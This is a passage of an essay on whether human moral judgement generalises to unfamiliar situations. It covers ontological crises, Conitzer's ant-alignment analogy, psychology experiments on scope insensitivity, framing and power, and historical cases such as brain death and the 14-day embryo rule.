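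Neither quantity can be measured in the moral case. Nobody can collect a representative sample of the situations people will face a century from now, or list the moral rules that human minds might learn from a given upbringing, so nobody can calculate d. The value of λ depends on the correct answers in unfamiliar situations, and philosophers disagree about whether such answers exist. Even the error rate in familiar cases is uncertain, though widespread agreement about those cases provides some evidence. The formula is still useful for identifying where people disagree. For example, an optimist might accept that future situations will be very different but argue that everyone has already learned the one rule that works in both familiar and unfamiliar situations.

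The limit also assumes a fixed collection of new cases, but people partly choose the situations they end up in, based on which ones they judge to be good. Someone who follows V₁ will choose 10 rather than face outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 10. If V₂ is correct, they are certain to be wrong there.

### When the concepts no longer apply

V₁ and V₂ both give an answer for every x, but people may also state what they value in concepts that no longer fit the world, so that their old values give no answer. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains.

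De Blanc imagined a program whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. The program's model is based on classical physics, and its designers defined the goal by how atoms move. They then replace the model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The program now has a better model of the world but no way to tell which states satisfy the goal.

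De Blanc proposed translating the new model into the old one. In his test case, a program aims to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which its model divides into four places. The program then learns that there are five. De Blanc searched for the mapping between the two models that made their predictions about movements and observations match as closely as possible. The best mapping he found matched the ends of one corridor to the ends of the other and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

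The answer is clear partly because the end of the corridor looks the same in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same mapping would give full value to the second place and about half value to the middle one. That translation is possible, but nothing in the old goal shows that it is right. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, says that most examples of such crises are ones people would find moderately easy to resolve, and looks for a harder one.

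In 2012, Dai took up de Blanc's observation that humans face ontological crises too. Dai wrote that people ordinarily divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person. Physics contains no persons or labels, and nobody knows how to restate human values in terms of particles. People manage by keeping their everyday picture and using physics only where it helps. Dai thought this was rather clever, but doubted that it would work in a future where minds could have countless copies or merge into groups without clear boundaries.

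The standard human example is less convincing. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* describes how a believer who loses faith in God may find that their old goals no longer make sense and has to rebuild them. Dai did not think this was much of a crisis, since a world of people and matter is not very different without gods. A reader objected that someone who derives every obligation from God's will would be left with none. Dai doubted that anyone's values work that way, because religious people often do things they believe God forbids.

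Another reader, who did not struggle to apply morality in daily life, denied that there was any crisis and asked for concrete examples of serious problems today. Dai answered by asking when a fetus or an animal can feel pain that matters morally. The reader thought the importance of a fetus's pain increased gradually during pregnancy, and saw no difficulty in that. Dai replied that most people do not have to deal with the problem yet but eventually will. The exchange suggests that an outdated concept can survive for a long time if hardly anyone has to make a decision that depends on its exact boundaries.

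Another reader offered a comparison from mathematics. Mathematicians have extended numbers from the integers to the real numbers without much trouble. They have also extended differentiation to include a "half derivative" alongside the first and second derivatives, but there are several ways to do this. The Riemann–Liouville and Caputo definitions both reproduce ordinary derivatives, but the half derivative of a constant is zero under Caputo and generally not zero under Riemann–Liouville. The ordinary cases do not determine which is the real half derivative, and mathematicians use whichever suits their purpose. Moral concepts may be like this. If so, people can choose how to extend "person" or "pain" to new cases, but they will not be discovering what the words meant all along.

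Dai also considered that there may be no acceptable extension. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so they would want a principled way to translate their values. But evolution put human world models together haphazardly, so there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy them. He hoped instead that someone would discover a general method for moving values from any model of the world to any other, which might solve many ethical problems at once. De Blanc's corridor is a very small step towards such a method.

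### The creatures in the game

Dai gave his most detailed example in 2018, in reply to a reader who trusted gut instincts more than grand moral theories. In the example, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer finds that a species of seemingly sentient creatures has evolved inside it. Dai asked whether the reader could answer a series of questions about the creatures by instinct. Another reader answered by applying the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts and perspectives is wrong, and worse the harder they are to replace.

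| Dai's question | The reader's answer, based on Aaronson's view |
|---|---|
| May the player shut down the game? | No |
| What if the player saves it first? | Yes, if someone might eventually resume it |
| What if the player saves it but does not plan to resume it? | Yes, on the same condition |
| What if the player cannot save it but could recreate the creatures from a stored number? | Unclear, because it depends on how one measures uniqueness |
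| What if many other copies are running elsewhere in the galaxy? | Yes, if someone needs the resources, but probably not just for fun |
| What if two identical copies are running on the same computer? | The same answer for one of the copies |
| What does the player owe the creatures in general, such as happier lives? | Nothing that follows from this view alone |

Never shutting down the game, just to be safe, also carries a risk. Dai pointed out that if shutting it down is permissible, keeping it running could waste a lot of resources that might have created more value elsewhere.

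Aaronson's view gives definite answers to several of the questions and fits ordinary killing well, since murder destroys a person nobody can replace. Dai objected that it gives the wrong reason for condemning murder. He quoted Aaronson's claim that deleting the last copy of a simulated person should count as murder because it deprives the rest of society of something irreplaceable. Dai imagined a universe containing only two isolated computers, with one creature in each. One creature can destroy the other's computer for a small reward. Since it never had access to the other creature's knowledge, it would lose nothing by doing so, and on Aaronson's reasoning it should destroy the computer.

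In Dai's other variation, the creature can read the other's thoughts and knows that it is suffering terribly without hope of relief. Aaronson's reasoning now supports keeping the victim alive as a source of knowledge, regardless of its suffering. Dai thought that the creatures' experiences should matter in both cases. He tentatively concluded that the player may shut down the original game only if the creatures' remaining lives would contain more bad experiences than good, unless their value to society outweighed this. He also suspected that saving the creatures without ever resuming them might be wrong if it deprived them of good lives. He said he was very unsure about all of this.

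The reader who had introduced Aaronson's view replied that it was not meant to hold in every imaginable case. The reader thought it made intuitive sense in a variety of real-life situations and in many unusual ones, including some that Dai had raised. Dai did not share that intuition about the unusual cases. The view's success in ordinary cases cannot settle their dispute, because it does not show why killing is wrong. An ordinary killing destroys irreplaceable knowledge, ends someone's experiences, deprives them of a future and bereaves their friends. Any of these harms could be the main reason it is wrong, and people seldom need to know which. In the game, the harms no longer all occur together, so rules based on different harms give different answers.

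Some of Dai's questions go further, raising cases where the concepts themselves no longer clearly apply. If the player saves the creatures and never resumes them, it is unclear whether they have died. If two identical copies are running, it is unclear whether deleting one kills anybody or merely removes a duplicate. Someone who is certain that killing is wrong, and certain why, can still be unable to answer. Similarly, if one voter can make a million copies of themselves, a belief in equal votes does not settle whether each copy gets a vote, because the principle presupposes that everyone knows how to count people.

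### Humans who serve ants

The game is strange, but people can at least describe it. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, expects AI systems far more intelligent than humans to have options that people cannot even imagine, and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best. No human can give a direct example, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* he puts humans in the AI's position. Through seven imaginary memoirs, he asks how humans would behave if they were devoted to doing what ants want, by the ants' own concepts.

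In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans do not know what to do. In the second, the humans have more freedom but a badly chosen goal. They get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they farm anteaters across much of the land and release them beside the colonies, where the humans kill them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because ants have no concept of a farm.

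The next three memoirs add restrictions to prevent such outcomes. In one, the humans may study the world but must keep doing the same tasks. In another, they may only give the ants information. In the third, they may take only actions that the ants would recognise. Each time, a fungus destroys many of the colonies. The humans understand the fungus and could probably develop a treatment, but ants could not ask for or approve of an antifungal drug.

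In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change what the ants hold sacred. The ant hill must stay as it is, so the ants remain on Earth while humans protect them by occupying other planets. The ants might have liked to live on other planets too, even in slightly different hills, but nobody can ask them because they don't know what a planet is.

The last memoir describes a council that tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it has decided that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has any meaning. An ant that understood relativity would have to be a very different creature, and its wishes might not reveal much about what present ants value. The council could avoid the problem by maximising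 the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be relying on its own opinion about what is good for ants. Carlsmith raised the same difficulty about idealised selves, but the gap between the actual and the idealised creature is much greater here.

Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory, though he does not claim to have covered every possibility. The comparison with ants may exaggerate the difficulty people face. Unlike ants, which cannot learn what a farm is, people can learn new concepts, teach them to one another and perhaps get help from AI. Conitzer takes this objection seriously but sees no reason to be confident that people could learn to understand everything important. He gives the example of quantum physics, which people still do not understand well intuitively about a century after it was first developed.

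But people can understand a situation without knowing how to judge it morally. Every fact in Dai's game is easy to grasp. A player could know exactly what the computer is doing, how many copies are running and what would happen if they stopped, and still not know whether stopping one would be wrong.

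## Evidence on moral judgement outside familiar conditions

People usually have some opinion about a case like the creatures in the game, even when they cannot say which rule supports it. How much to trust that opinion depends partly on how they formed it. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), the psychologist Joshua Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional responses, like the urge to jump in after a drowning child. The manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is slower but can help people work out what to do in situations nobody has faced before.

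Greene knows of only three ways for the automatic settings to get the information they need. Genes carry lessons from people's ancestors, such as a readiness to fear snakes. Culture can teach people to fear guns even if they have never been hurt by one. People also learn by trial and error, as when a child touches a hot stove. Greene says it would be "a cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good moral instincts about a problem when none of these had given them enough experience of it. He strongly suspects that climate change, global terrorism and global poverty are problems of this kind. He advises relying less on emotional responses to them and more on reasoning.

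Greene also argues, more controversially, that people should lean towards judging by consequences when a problem is unfamiliar. He believes, based on brain scans, that judgements about rules and duties come mainly from emotional responses, and judgements about the best overall consequences mainly from reasoning. The human-safety argument relies only on the weaker claim that moral intuitions become less trustworthy where experience has not prepared people for the question.

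### What makes a problem unfamiliar

Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, argues that philosophers should abandon the concepts of familiar and unfamiliar problems because they are too unclear to use. Greene treats learning to drive as an unfamiliar problem, but Dale points out that a learner has inherited abilities to judge distance and follow moving objects, and has probably spent years as a passenger. If that much relevant experience makes a problem familiar, then no problem is unfamiliar. But if any new detail is enough to make a problem unfamiliar, almost every decision counts, since even a doctor treating an ancient disease has a new patient and different medicines.

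His examples do show that there is no sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar problems. The human-safety argument doesn't need one, since experience can prepare people more or less well, just as the messages a spam filter receives can be more or less like those it learned from. A harder problem is that Greene defines an unfamiliar problem as one with which people have inadequate experience. If "adequate" means enough to produce good intuitions, then intuitions about unfamiliar problems are unreliable by definition, and the only difficulty is finding out which problems are unfamiliar.

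How strange a situation looks is a poor guide to whether human judgement will fail in it. *Cognitive Miracles*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, points out that human ancestors saw few two-dimensional animations, yet people watching their first cartoon easily follow how things move. They seem to have quick, built-in principles about motion that also work for drawings. One may be that a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. This is false, but it gives fast and fairly accurate predictions wherever friction slows things down. It would fail in empty space, where a thrown object keeps going. Someone unaware of these principles could easily expect trouble in the wrong situation, because a cartoon looks much stranger than a ball thrown in a vacuum.

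Moral psychologists know much less about the principles behind quick moral judgements, so they need an indirect test of when to trust such judgements. *Cognitive Miracles* quotes the psychologist Robin Hogarth's advice to trust an intuition when past experience is representative of the present situation and included plenty of valid feedback. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, sets almost the same two conditions for good intuitions: a representative set of cases to learn from, which is the human counterpart of a training distribution, and a "trainer" whose feedback matches the values one holds. In his example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba. An instructor who rewards the wrong catch will also produce a bad fisher, however many fish the pupil sees.

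Greene was answering the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks moral intuitions hold more wisdom than many psychologists allow. Railton describes a fictional defence lawyer who senses that her careful arguments are not reaching the jury, so she drops her detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Greene agrees that such intuitions can reflect lessons from long experience. But the lawyer has faced many juries and learned each time whether she had won, while nobody has had that kind of practice in deciding what a person owes to copies of themselves.

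The condition about feedback is hard to meet even in everyday life. People quickly find out whether others approve of what they did, but approval shows whether an act was right only if the others judge well. Greene expects this to cause the most trouble in disputes between groups, where each side's upbringing may reinforce its own view. He has also suggested using disagreement as a warning sign. If two parties know the relevant facts and still disagree about what to do, at least one side's intuitions are probably mistaken, so both should be wary. This test cannot detect mistakes that everyone makes.

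### Lives in large numbers

A question can become unfamiliar just because the numbers in it grow. Many people have tried to help an injured bird, but hardly anyone has had to decide the fate of 200,000. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in shopping malls what they would pay to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Separate groups read that a plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the differences were not statistically significant. The largest plan would save a hundred times as many birds as the smallest, but people offered only 10% more for it on average.

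Economists call this *scope insensitivity*. People may picture a single bird soaked in oil and pay according to how bad the picture makes them feel, whatever the number of birds. A commenter on *Scope Insensitivity*, a LessWrong post about such findings, offered a more charitable explanation. Someone might gladly spend $100 to save ten swans but be unable to spend $1,000,000 to save 100,000, even if they thought the swans were worth it. People may also be working out their fair share of the cost. Limited budgets explain why payments cannot rise a hundredfold, but they are a less convincing explanation for why payments hardly rose at all, because most people who can afford $80 can afford $100.

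The survey also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so anyone who thought in percentages saw three small problems of roughly the same size.

Other surveys have produced similar results. In one, Americans were willing to pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in their states than to protect one. But these surveys were part of a fierce dispute about whether economists should use such questions at all, and the oil company Exxon paid for some of the best-known tests. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson counts more than 30 tests with separate groups, rejecting the critics' claim that few other such tests exist. According to the OECD, the method is still controversial after thousands of studies. The bird survey is therefore weak evidence of a general moral failing. It also asked people what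 they would pay, not which outcome was better.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, people compared two possible civilisations that were equally happy but differed tenfold in size, and rated their preference from 1 (strongly preferring the smaller) to 7 (strongly preferring the larger). The average rating was 5.12 for 1,000 people against 10,000, 4.33 for a million against ten million, and 3.71, a slight preference for the smaller, for a billion against ten billion. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the typical participant said about a million.

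The researchers had told participants that these civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation, and they excluded people who did not accept this. Several of the remaining participants still mentioned overcrowding in their comments. Caviola and colleagues are not sure why people turned against very large populations, but worry about overcrowding is a plausible reason. In ordinary life, more people in one place does mean more crowding, and the worry may persist even when a scenario rules crowding out, much as the image classifier keeps relying on sand when there are no camels in the picture.

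The next experiments tested how much people care about a population's average happiness and how much they care about its total. Most philosophers who favour the total accept that it leads to what Derek Parfit named the *Repugnant Conclusion*: a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of perfectly happy people. Participants mostly cared about both quantities but gave great weight to the average. They preferred 1,000 people at happiness level 100 to a billion people at level 50, although the billion would have half a million times as much total happiness. This preference is hard to call a mistake, since considering only the total leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

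Their answers about suffering are much easier to fault. In an experiment with 482 people, Caviola and colleagues asked about half of them to compare 1,000 people at level −100 with a population containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at level −10. (The rest judged happy populations.) All participants had accepted that lives below zero are not worth living. The second population contains more suffering, 110,000 units instead of 100,000, but its average is better, −55 instead of −100. On average, participants preferred the second population, even though it differed only by the addition of 1,000 miserable people.

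Other participants in the same series of experiments said that creating unhappy people was bad. If the same people hold both views, their judgements conflict, which is a mistake by even the most modest standard. Some may have misread the question as asking which civilisation they would rather be born into, which would give them a good reason to look at the average. The scale was also hard to use. In a related experiment, about a quarter of the original 622 participants did not identify level 0 as feeling neither good nor bad, though including them did not change the pattern of results.

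Some participants were told to follow their first gut reaction, and others to think long and hard. Thinking moved people towards judging by total welfare, which gives the more defensible answer in the choice about suffering. But the effect was small, and it was not statistically significant for unhappy populations alone. All these participants were Americans answering online for less than 50 cents, so those told to think long and hard may not have thought for very long.

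### The same case in a different order

A person who judges well should give the same answer to a moral question whichever question came before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether philosophers do this, using several pairs of cases, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer them one's own. The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's.

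*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether training and reflection reduce bias in philosophers' moral judgements. The study recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two of three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In Switch, the person diverts the vehicle onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In Push, the person shoves a man in front of the vehicle, and in Drop, the person pulls a lever that drops him through a trapdoor into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

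People who saw Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, while those who had just read one of the other cases gave it 4.2. Participants also read about two programmes to fight an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Some participants were told how many people would be saved, and others how many would die, although the numbers were equivalent.

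| Answer | Under one condition | Under the other | Smallest share of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch are equally bad | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) | 21% |
| Drop and Switch are equally bad | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) | 24% |
| Take the gamble (philosophers) | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") | 47% |
| Take the gamble (others) | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") | 40% |

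The last two rows combine the disease case with a similar one about a nuclear accident. The final column is the difference between the two percentages. If 24% of people give a particular answer in one order and 45% in the other, the answers of at least 21% must depend on the order. The true share could be higher, because people whose answers change in opposite directions cancel out.

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants, but order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who specialised in ethics or claimed expertise on these very problems were no less affected. The experts were slightly more affected, though that difference could be due to chance. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*,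 a guest post on Daily Nous, reports that other researchers have since confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgements.

Unfamiliarity does not easily explain these results. More than three-quarters of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem, and knowing it did not help. Hogarth's test suggests that this is because they lacked the feedback that would improve their judgement. Philosophers may discuss the problem for decades without ever learning whether their answer was right. People could likewise get used to many new moral problems without getting any better at judging them.

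The instability has limits. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. For instance, 62% or 46% of them, depending on the order, accepted that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find this effect in the later study, where the figures were 59% and 62%. Order had the most effect on the case that people rated closest to neutral. Ratings of Switch moved by one point around an average of 3.7, near the middle of the scale, while ratings of Push moved by only 0.3 around an average of 5.3.

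The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton reviewed experiments like these in 2016 and found that framing leaves most judgements unchanged. Three of the four rows in the table are compatible with that conclusion for a majority of people, and even in the fourth, slightly more than half of the philosophers could have answered the same way under either wording. The disease case is unusual because the two programmes save 200 people each on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths loses nothing if the wording changes their choice. An unfamiliar choice may be more dangerous if people feel equally undecided about it but one option is far worse.

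Demaree-Cotton's point concerns stability, but stable judgements can still be wrong. Participants rated Push worse than Drop, 5.3 against 4.5, although both use a man's death to save five. Yet when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way, only about one in eight said it was, and most said it made no moral difference. Many people therefore seem to respond to a factor they would not accept as a reason, and they would do so whatever order they saw the cases in.

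### New cases that people judge well

People sometimes handle a new case by asking a question that has served them before. In experiments by Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020), participants read about fishermen who share a lake and could catch many more fish with a new hook. A few people could use it without harm, but the fish would die out if many did. Participants judged it less acceptable for one fisherman to use the hook when many others wanted to use it too. They were in effect asking what would happen if everybody who felt the same way did the same thing. Levine and colleagues' mathematical model of this reasoning predicted the pattern of answers.

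None of the participants had any experience with the hook, so this is an example of people generalising from old cases to a new one. It is an easy example, because overfishing is an old problem and the story specified exactly how many users would be too many. It resembles the cartoon more than the ball in a vacuum. A new technology that damages something people have never had to protect would be a harder test.

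Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) presented three trolley cases to 70,000 participants in 42 countries. The share of people willing to sacrifice one person to save five varied by country, but in every country people approved of diverting the trolley more readily than of pushing a man into its path. This is evidence against one version of Dai's claim, in which human values outside the familiar range amount to random extrapolation, because random answers would not follow the same pattern in all 42 countries.

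Widespread agreement does not show that the judgement is correct. Greene thinks the common horror at pushing comes largely from learning. Pushing people usually hurts them and hardly ever saves anyone, so the reaction is a very good guide in ordinary life. In the trolley case, however, pushing the man saves more lives than it ends, and Greene describes the intuitive responses as "the right answers to the wrong questions". A defender of the intuition would reply that pushing a man to his death is wrong in this case too. The data cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect people everywhere to feel the same horror.

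If Greene is right, agreement makes the problem worse by making errors harder to notice. People who extrapolate at random will disagree with one another, which may prompt them to think again, but nobody will object if human minds all extend the same lesson too far in the same direction.

### Sudden power

Gaining power over other people puts someone in an unfamiliar situation without any new technology. A remark preserved on Issawiki suggests that human friendliness is largely a way of cooperating with others of similar power, and that it often breaks down when someone gains much more. A kind person and a merely prudent one behave alike as long as other people can retaliate, so their friends, and perhaps they themselves, may not know which they are until that changes.

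The best-known psychological theory of power comes from a 2003 article by Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson. They proposed that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with less restraint, while a lack of power makes them pay more attention to threats and to what others think. If so, powerful people would be more likely to treat others as means to their own ends. The article reviewed earlier findings and did not report a new test of the theory.

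Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) tested whether the effect of power depends on how much people care about being moral. They first measured how important it was to participants to be a caring, fair and generous person. Some participants then wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Afterwards, each participant could take between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool. Taking more improved their own chance of winning $100, but if people took too much, nobody would win.

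Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, however much they cared about being moral. Among those who had written about power, people who cared less took about 7.5 and people who cared more took about 5.5. A brief reminder of power was enough to reveal a difference between the two groups that had not appeared under ordinary conditions. The idea that power simply corrupts does not predict the improvement among those who cared more.

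However, writing for a few minutes is very different from holding real power, and a one-point difference in a game may not lead to cruelty or generosity in office. Experiments that try to change behaviour by making people feel powerful also have a mixed record. In 2015, for example, Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated a famous experiment on "power poses" with 200 participants, several times as many as the original. Standing in an expansive posture made people report feeling more powerful, but it did not change their hormone levels or their willingness to take risks. Ranehill and colleagues tested a different method, so their result does not refute that of DeCelles and colleagues, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a single laboratory result in this area.

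Many people in history behaved terribly once nobody could stop them. These cases involve real power, but people who seek power may already differ from others before they get it. Researchers would learn more from people who receive power by accident, if they could find enough of them.

### Inconsistency and error

Dai asked psychologists for empirical evidence of how serious human safety problems are, which these experiments mostly do not provide. They show that people give different answers to what is arguably the same question. If there is a right answer that does not depend on the wording, at least one of those answers must be wrong. At least 47% of the philosophers would choose differently between the two rescue programmes under the two wordings, so at least 23% of answers, averaged across the two wordings, would be mistaken, but the experiment does not show which ones.

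An experiment that uses only odd cases also cannot show that mistakes become more common as situations become less familiar. Premise 2 of the human-safety argument requires people to be wrong considerably more often in new cases than in familiar ones, so testing it means comparing the two. If people's judgements about lending money or keeping promises depend on wording as much as their judgements about odd cases do, then human judgement is unsteady in general, and unfamiliarity does not make it worse. Caviola and colleagues come closest to the right comparison because they varied the size of a population and kept the question the same. They found that preferences reversed as the numbers grew, but they had no independent way to tell which preference was correct.

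A direct study would need a standard of correctness separate from the quick judgements it tests. One option is people's own later views. Researchers could start with everyday questions, such as ones about medical consent, and move gradually to questions about people who can copy themselves or permanently change their own desires. A separate group would rate how much experience people have with each situation, and the researchers would match the cases for complexity and stakes. Participants would give a quick judgement of each case and say how confident they were. They would then spend several weeks learning the facts, hearing the best arguments on each side and discussing the cases before judging them again.

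People might adopt whichever view they heard last, so the researchers would give different groups the material in different orders. If the groups reached the same conclusion, the researchers could count an initial judgement as mistaken when it conflicted with that conclusion. They would count the case as unresolved if the groups disagreed, since it would be unclear whether there was a right answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mistakes from 10% to 20%, they would need about 200 independent judgements of each kind.

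Dai's strong claim predicts that mistakes become much more common once the questions go even slightly beyond everyday life. On the weak claim, mistakes would stay rare except in a few cases that nearly everyone gets wrong. People's reported confidence would matter almost as much. If it falls as they make more mistakes, they have a warning they could act on, whereas confident mistakes would be more dangerous.

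This design still relies on careful thought to correct quick judgements, but people may keep the same error after weeks of discussion. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a community and defining its values exactly. Participants would learn those values from feedback on a narrow range of cases, then decide for the community in cases far outside that range. Researchers could measure every mistake against the defined values. But participants might extend someone else's values more or less carefully than their own.

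## How technology changes the moral choices people face

History, as well as experiments, provides evidence about unfamiliar choices. New machines and medicines have repeatedly given whole societies choices that nobody's upbringing had covered, and historians can see what people decided and how long they took. This evidence bears on premise 3 of the human-safety argument, that technology moves important decisions outside the familiar range.

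### Acts with a longer reach

Some technologies make new kinds of action possible. Before doctors could test embryos for inherited disease, the birth of a severely disabled child was a matter of fate, and the parents' moral question was how to live with it. Swierstra (2013) points out in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* that once the test exists, parents who decline it have also made a choice, and other people may ask them to justify it. Philosophers often say that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Swierstra adds that a new ability can therefore create a new duty. Someone who learns to swim, for example, may now have a duty to save a drowning person.

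Technology also changes whom people have to consider. Swierstra thinks embryos became moral subjects only once technology made them visible, and expects brain scans to do something similar for animals. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) adds robots, whose moral claims on people are already disputed. Existing concepts may also not fit new situations. *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* (Hillenbrink and Löhr) gives the examples of ventilators, autonomous weapons and gene editing, which challenge the concepts of death, responsibility and health respectively.

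The philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) was more worried about scale. He thought that people could now make far more than they could imagine or feel. Fuchs calls this mismatch the "Promethean gap" in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. Anders complained in 1956 that people can bomb hundreds of thousands but cannot mourn them enough, and that the human capacity to feel "limps behind our deed" (quoted in Dawsey, 2026).

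Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* explains that Anders blamed this on ordinary limits of imagination, not wickedness, and that these limits had caused no trouble while people's acts were small. People understand what it means to kill one person in cold blood, but faced with a hundred thousand deaths they fall back on calculation. The same limit may explain why shoppers offered about as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

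According to The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024), Anders's remedy was for people to force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger warrants. They may not be able to, since Anders himself counted fear among the feelings that people are unable or unwilling to have in full. Anyone who managed it would still need to know which dangers deserved that fear.

Hans Jonas, who like Anders had studied under Martin Heidegger, wrote about distance. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier ethics assumed acts of short reach. Their good and bad effects fell nearby and soon, on people the agent could see, so a decent person did not need to be able to predict the distant future. Modern technology has effects that build up over generations and may be irreversible. Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to find out what their acts will do, and to preserve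 the conditions for human life. (Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu later used a similar diagnosis to argue for improving human moral psychology by biomedical means.)

Jonas may have exaggerated how different the past was. Polynesian settlers hunted New Zealand's giant moa to extinction within about two centuries of arriving, without any modern technology. But the number of acts with distant effects has certainly grown. Danaher and Sætra suggest, as a hypothesis, that technology tends to reduce the immediate drawbacks of a choice and increase the later ones. For example, the benefits of the car were obvious at once, but its damage to the climate became apparent much later.

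Distance can also hide victims. Following Anders, Swierstra says that modern weapons cut the tie between killer and victim, so that an official can press a button, kill people on the other side of the world and go home to dinner. But he notes that technology can also partly restore the tie, as when a drone crew watches someone so long before killing them that the crew may form an unwanted bond with them.

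People seem to have done much better in some of these cases than in others. None of this shows that they choose badly when technology changes their choices.

### The ventilator and the definition of death

Mechanical ventilators, which came into use in the early 1950s, could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped showing any activity. Until then, the heart, lungs and brain had nearly always failed within minutes of one another, so nobody needed to know which of them determined whether a patient was dead. The ventilator caused a small ontological crisis because doctors could no longer use their existing concept of death to decide whether some patients were dead.

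*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes the confusion that followed. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of such patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957, anaesthesiologists turned to Pope Pius XII, who replied that defining death was a job for doctors. One American newspaper took him to mean that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such patients alive, while another took him to mean that doctors could switch off the machines.

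Surgeons carried out the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and the first heart transplant in 1967. A heart donor has to be dead but still have working organs. At a symposium in 1966, specialists disagreed about whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing it merely to obtain organs.

In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School published criteria for what became known as brain death. The criteria soon became authoritative. Surgeons could still take vital organs only from the dead, but some patients who would previously have been considered alive now counted as dead. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) treats this as a case where a new concept shaped the moral effect of a new machine, the ventilator. The usual view is that moral judgement adapted over about fifteen years.

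Jonas would have rejected that verdict. He did not object to switching off the ventilator of a patient in an irreversible coma. But he thought that nobody knew exactly where life ended and that a definition could not supply that knowledge. He therefore opposed keeping the machine running so that surgeons could take organs from a body that might still be alive. If he was right, accepting the definition was a failure of judgement that served everyone's interests except the donor's. Nickel and colleagues report similar criticisms, that the committee cared too much about transplants and that its account of death was philosophically shallow. Some religious groups still do not accept brain death, and in 2023 the American body that drafts model state laws paused its attempt to revise the legal definition because the people involved could not agree.

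### Embryos and the fourteenth day

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in England in July 1978. Human embryos could now exist in a laboratory dish, and scientists wanted to study them. In 1979, an American advisory board proposed limiting this research to the first 14 days after fertilisation. A British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended in 1984 that research be legal up to the same limit, and Parliament wrote it into law in 1990. At about 14 days, an embryo develops the *primitive streak*, the first sign of the body's main axis, and can no longer split into twins.

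The Warnock committee never agreed on the moral status of an embryo, and three of its members opposed all embryo research. Warnock defended the exact limit of 14 days partly on the practical ground that anyone can count to 14. Within twelve years of the first IVF birth, people who disagreed deeply had a clear rule that the authorities could enforce. Moral judgement adapted, if its task was to find a policy they could all live under. People still disagree about whether the rule is right. The Catholic Church holds that an embryo deserves protection from conception, so in its view the rule has permitted grave wrongs from the start. Many scientists think the rule is too strict.

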